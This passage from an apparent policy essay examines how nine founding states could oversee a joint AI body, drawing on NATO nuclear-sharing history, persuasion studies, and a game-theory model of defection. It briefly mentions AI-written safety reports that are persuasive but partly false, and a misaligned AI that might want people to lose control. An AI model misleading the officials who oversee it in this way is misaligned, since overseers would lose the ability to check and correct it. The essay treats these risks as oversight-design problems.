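If the body asked to unlock a new model, a careful official would want to see tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. The official would also ask who could use the model, what safeguards it would have, and whether the file is the one the testers examined. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the official would have to judge from the size of the run, the data and what the previous model could do.

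The founders could check some of this without learning any secrets. A file's fingerprint shows whether the file is the version that passed the tests. A zero-knowledge proof, which Sastry and colleagues suggest for claims about planned runs, might show that a run stays below an agreed size. But such a proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has an exact definition of a safe model, so somebody would still have to read the test results and judge whether the model is safe.

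That means sharing sensitive information. Sastry and colleagues note that even inside an AI company, only a few employees may know some of the details a regulator would ask for. A leak could help competitors and rival states copy the model, and each of the nine governments would be another place it could leak from. The body would have a good reason to tell the founders as little as possible, and a director with something to hide could give the same reason. As a compromise, each founder's experts could read the documents on the body's premises and take home only their conclusions.

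Governments have little practice at checking what AI developers tell them. In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the US and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none had an independent technical way to confirm them. Founding states that host data centres could at least monitor electricity use and ask why a site used far more power than its declared work should need, though they could not tell from the meter what the extra computing was for.

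### Advice from the body and its AI

NATO's commanders would also have had to persuade politicians to let them use nuclear weapons. In a 1968 exercise, staff officers practised writing the requests. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how the alliance planned to make these decisions, reports that one participant saw the officers working to make the military situation look desperate enough to win approval. They did this even though they were on the same side as the politicians and it was only an exercise. A director of the joint AI body who badly wanted to start a training run would have more reason to slant a request, and would have an AI to help write it.

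AI can already change people's minds about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Refining a model after its main training made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27 per cent. These percentages are relative increases in the models' persuasive effect, not the share of people who changed their minds.

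Making the models larger or tailoring their arguments to each person mattered less than how the models were refined and instructed. The gains in persuasiveness came from the models' ability to find and use information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This should worry the founders, because the body's managers would control how its models are refined and instructed. An official might receive a long, detailed and partly false safety report and have no time to check it.

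The experiments did not test officials who have advisers and weeks to decide. But expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice from a machine. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20.

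As a simple precaution, each founder's experts could write down their own judgement before they see the body's. The founders would first need to hire such experts. If each of the nine founders hired 30 people at $500,000 a year apiece, the total would be $135 million a year, which is affordable beside training runs of $500 million. Finding the people would be harder, particularly for a small country, because the body would want to hire them too. An expert who hopes to work there next year may also be reluctant to recommend a refusal.

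Several founders could share a team, but then one mistake, or one dishonest expert, would mislead all of them. Three teams that don't see each other's work until they have finished might be a reasonable compromise.

### Why they might approve anyway

Most requests would be harmless, which would make it hard to stay alert for a dangerous one. Suppose one weekly licence renewal in 500 deserves a refusal, and a state's experts wrongly object to 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They would raise about 25 false alarms for every real danger. If each alarm stopped the data centres for a few days, ministers would probably learn to overrule their experts long before a real danger arose.

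A key-holder can check requests carefully and still approve nearly all of them. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. But its presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of cases. The founders could publish how often each key-holder refuses requests or has them changed, because one that never does either is probably not checking them.

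Refusing also becomes more expensive as countries come to rely on the body's AI. If a month without the AI would cost a country $5 billion, and the disaster it fears would cost $500 billion, a month-long refusal that would certainly prevent the disaster makes sense once the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. If greater reliance raises the cost of that month to $50 billion, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. The founders could keep this cost down by making sure hospitals and tax offices can switch to another model, even a worse one.

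Some governments may not want the responsibility. In the mid-1950s, members of the Danish government worried about having a say in the use of nuclear weapons, because Denmark would come under strong pressure to say no if the public found out. The holder of a key share could face blame for a disaster it approved or for an expensive shutdown that proved unnecessary. An official who thinks three other founders are about to refuse may also prefer to let a fourth take the blame.

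The body needs only six approvals, so it could try to win them by offering individual governments cheap access, a new data centre or priority for the next model. Such offers could be legal. NATO's members made many separate arrangements about nuclear weapons, and Britain, West Germany and Italy each obtained promises from Washington that other allies did not have. The founders could require the body to publish every agreement it makes with a member, which would at least let the others see whose judgement might be influenced.

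### How long it takes to consult

Even governments that want to refuse may not decide in time. In a NATO exercise in 1975, American officials worried about how long requests took to reach the allies' capitals. NATO commanders were therefore supposed to send a warning message before the request, so that governments could start discussing it.

Practice would help, but only if the people who would make the decision take part. A prime minister who has never practised refusing a licence is unlikely to do it well at short notice. After the 1975 exercise, the West German ambassador complained that other countries had not sent senior officials. An American review of a similar exercise in 1977 found that players tended to skip the complicated procedures for getting 15 nations to go to war together. No political leaders took part in Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons.

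Licences that expire by default should solve much of this problem, because silence then counts as refusal. But if a computer automatically renews licences or approves sealed machines, silence counts as consent again.

A partial remedy is to let the automatic signer's authority expire. An official might have to renew it in person every month, after meeting with the country's experts. The signer would still handle the thousands of routine signatures, but the body would stop within about a month if nobody renewed that authority. In an emergency, any founder could suspend automatic signing everywhere for 48 hours, giving the others time to meet.

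### The Multilateral Force

In the 1960s NATO spent several years discussing nuclear weapons that many countries would control together. In December 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, suggested giving the alliance five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles if the Europeans could devise a way to manage them. The plan later changed to surface ships with crews from several countries. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* describes a fleet of 25 ships with eight missiles each. Under President Kennedy's guidelines, a committee would have to vote unanimously before anyone could fire (Kustnetsov, 2004, *The Multilateral Force debates*).

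The main purpose was political. The US wanted to give West Germany a role in nuclear defence so that it would not build its own bomb or join a French force. The governments disagreed about who should have a veto and what it was for. At a White House meeting in December 1964, the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, foresaw "at least three vetoes": one each for the US and Britain, one shared by the non-nuclear countries, and perhaps another for West Germany. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), this raised the question of whether the veto should be physical as well as legal. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, said he had told the Russians that the force would put German fingers on the "safety catch", not the trigger.

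West German officials saw a drawback in letting too many governments veto the use of nuclear weapons. They wanted a quick decision if the Soviet army invaded, because a late one would probably mean nuclear explosions deep inside their own country. They also thought the nuclear threat would frighten the Soviet Union less if several governments could stop it from being carried out.

Sailors from different countries worked together without trouble on an American destroyer, which sailed until the end of 1965 with about half its crew from other NATO countries. But France opposed the force and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if West Germany joined. At the same time, France was pressing the Germans to accept lower grain prices, and many observers came to see the two disputes as one. Britain was reluctant and proposed a different force. According to *The NPT and the Origins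 of NATO's Nuclear…* (Alberque, 2017), the Soviet Union said it would sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if the US dropped the plan.

President Johnson stopped pushing for the force, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) directed American officials not to press for a binding agreement. It also required American consent to fire the weapons, although the US would reconsider if Europe ever united under one political authority. The force was never created. According to a U.S. State Department history, a Nuclear Planning Group in which allies could discuss nuclear policy replaced it in December 1966.

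The force failed for other reasons besides the number of vetoes, and those may have mattered more. But the American veto left the allies with little to gain. They would have helped to pay for a force they could not use without American consent, while the US would still have had 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons outside it. A joint AI body would have more to offer its smaller members if its models were better than any they could get elsewhere.

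The precedent is less encouraging about Forethought's voting rule. That rule would let any six founders unlock the weights over American objections. The US refused to accept anything like this for the missiles, so it might well demand a compulsory share of the key. The other founders should be wary of accepting consultation in place of their own shares. NATO's smaller members got a right to express their views "if time permits", and in 1974 the US told them that these discussions were not meant to produce a collective view.

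Delay is less of a problem for the joint AI body than for a nuclear deterrent. A training run can usually wait a week for a decision, but a deterrent loses much of its value if the decision to fire takes that long.

### Extortion and delay

Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to veto AI development often. They think a veto would mainly give countries that are falling behind a way to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology, which those countries might call extortion.

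Unanimity is particularly bad for urgent corrections. If the body finds a flaw in the software that checks licences, and all nine founders must sign the repair, one of them can hold it up to win a concession or because it has learned to exploit the flaw. A majority could extend the old rules to keep the chips running, but that would leave the flaw in place. Aarne and Petrie point out that new safety rules face a related problem, because the approver least worried about the risk decides whether everybody gets them.

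The founders could let any six of them approve an emergency repair that lapses after 30 days unless all nine confirm it, but the six could abuse this new power. Aarne and Petrie warn that a large majority could write rules to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. Ideally the chips would reject such rules automatically, but nobody knows how to define an unfair rule precisely enough for a chip to detect it.

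Fallback rules that guarantee minimum compute would make every veto less frightening. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights, and would let anyone use clusters about as large as criminals could get anyway. This might be too generous for a joint body, since 64 chips can run Kimi K3. It would be safer to guarantee only the use of models that the founders had already approved. Aarne and Petrie think such a guarantee would be very hard to build into the earliest chips of this kind.

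Each pause also gives developers outside the scheme time to catch up. The body would lead by about ten months if it trained with ten times as much compute as anyone else, but by only about five if it trained with three times as much. The founders could therefore pause for a month or two to investigate a warning and still be ahead, but a year's deadlock would probably lose them the lead, perhaps to a careless project. Sastry and colleagues note that giving many parties a veto has sometimes blocked progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

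The director would surely make this argument against every refusal, and sometimes it would be correct. To judge it, the founders would need their own estimate of how far behind the outsiders were.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would keep an agreement on AI. Two rival blocs can cooperate or race. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth more, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth nothing. Breaking the agreement first does not pay if

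value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after defecting first < 1

They suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. They base the 10 per cent partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so defecting isn't worthwhile if the chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent.

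If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, defecting is never worthwhile, even for a bloc that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but their own formula gives 1 minus that fraction. The two agree only when winning is worth 2. When it is worth 1.5, the threshold is a 33 per cent risk, not 67 per cent.

The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent, because a failed gamble would be less bad.

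Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on inspection to be more stable than those based on locked chips. If one bloc cheats and the other finds out quickly, both can race, and each has a roughly even chance of winning. With locked chips, a bloc that has secretly learned to open its own would gain a longer lead while the other bloc's chips stayed locked.

The founders of a joint body would be in a weaker position than a rival bloc. Countries in good standing would have promised not to train their own frontier models, so if the body defected, they could not race it and could only try to stop it. The body's chance of winning would be roughly the chance that their refusal failed.

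The values would differ too. A director with power and a good salary might still value control of the world's best AI ten times as highly as what they already have. The model hardly works for a misaligned AI, because the AI might want people to lose control, which is a catastrophe for the two blocs.

The table uses the same 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The last column is based on the assumptions that the founders decide independently, that four refusals are enough, and that refusing actually stops the body.

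| Who might defect | Value of winning | Refusal must succeed at least | Each founder must refuse at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the values in Aarne and Petrie's example | 1.5 | 26% of the time | 30% of the time |
| Someone more ambitious | 2 | 44% | 37% |
| A director who values control very highly | 10 | 89% | 59% |

These requirements look surprisingly easy to meet. Nine governments could deter even the very ambitious director if each refused in only three of every five cases where it should.

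But the founders would not decide independently if they all relied on the body for information. If the director had a 50% chance of hiding the warning signs from all nine, their refusal would succeed at most half the time, however determined they were. That might still deter the first two defectors in the table, but not the third.
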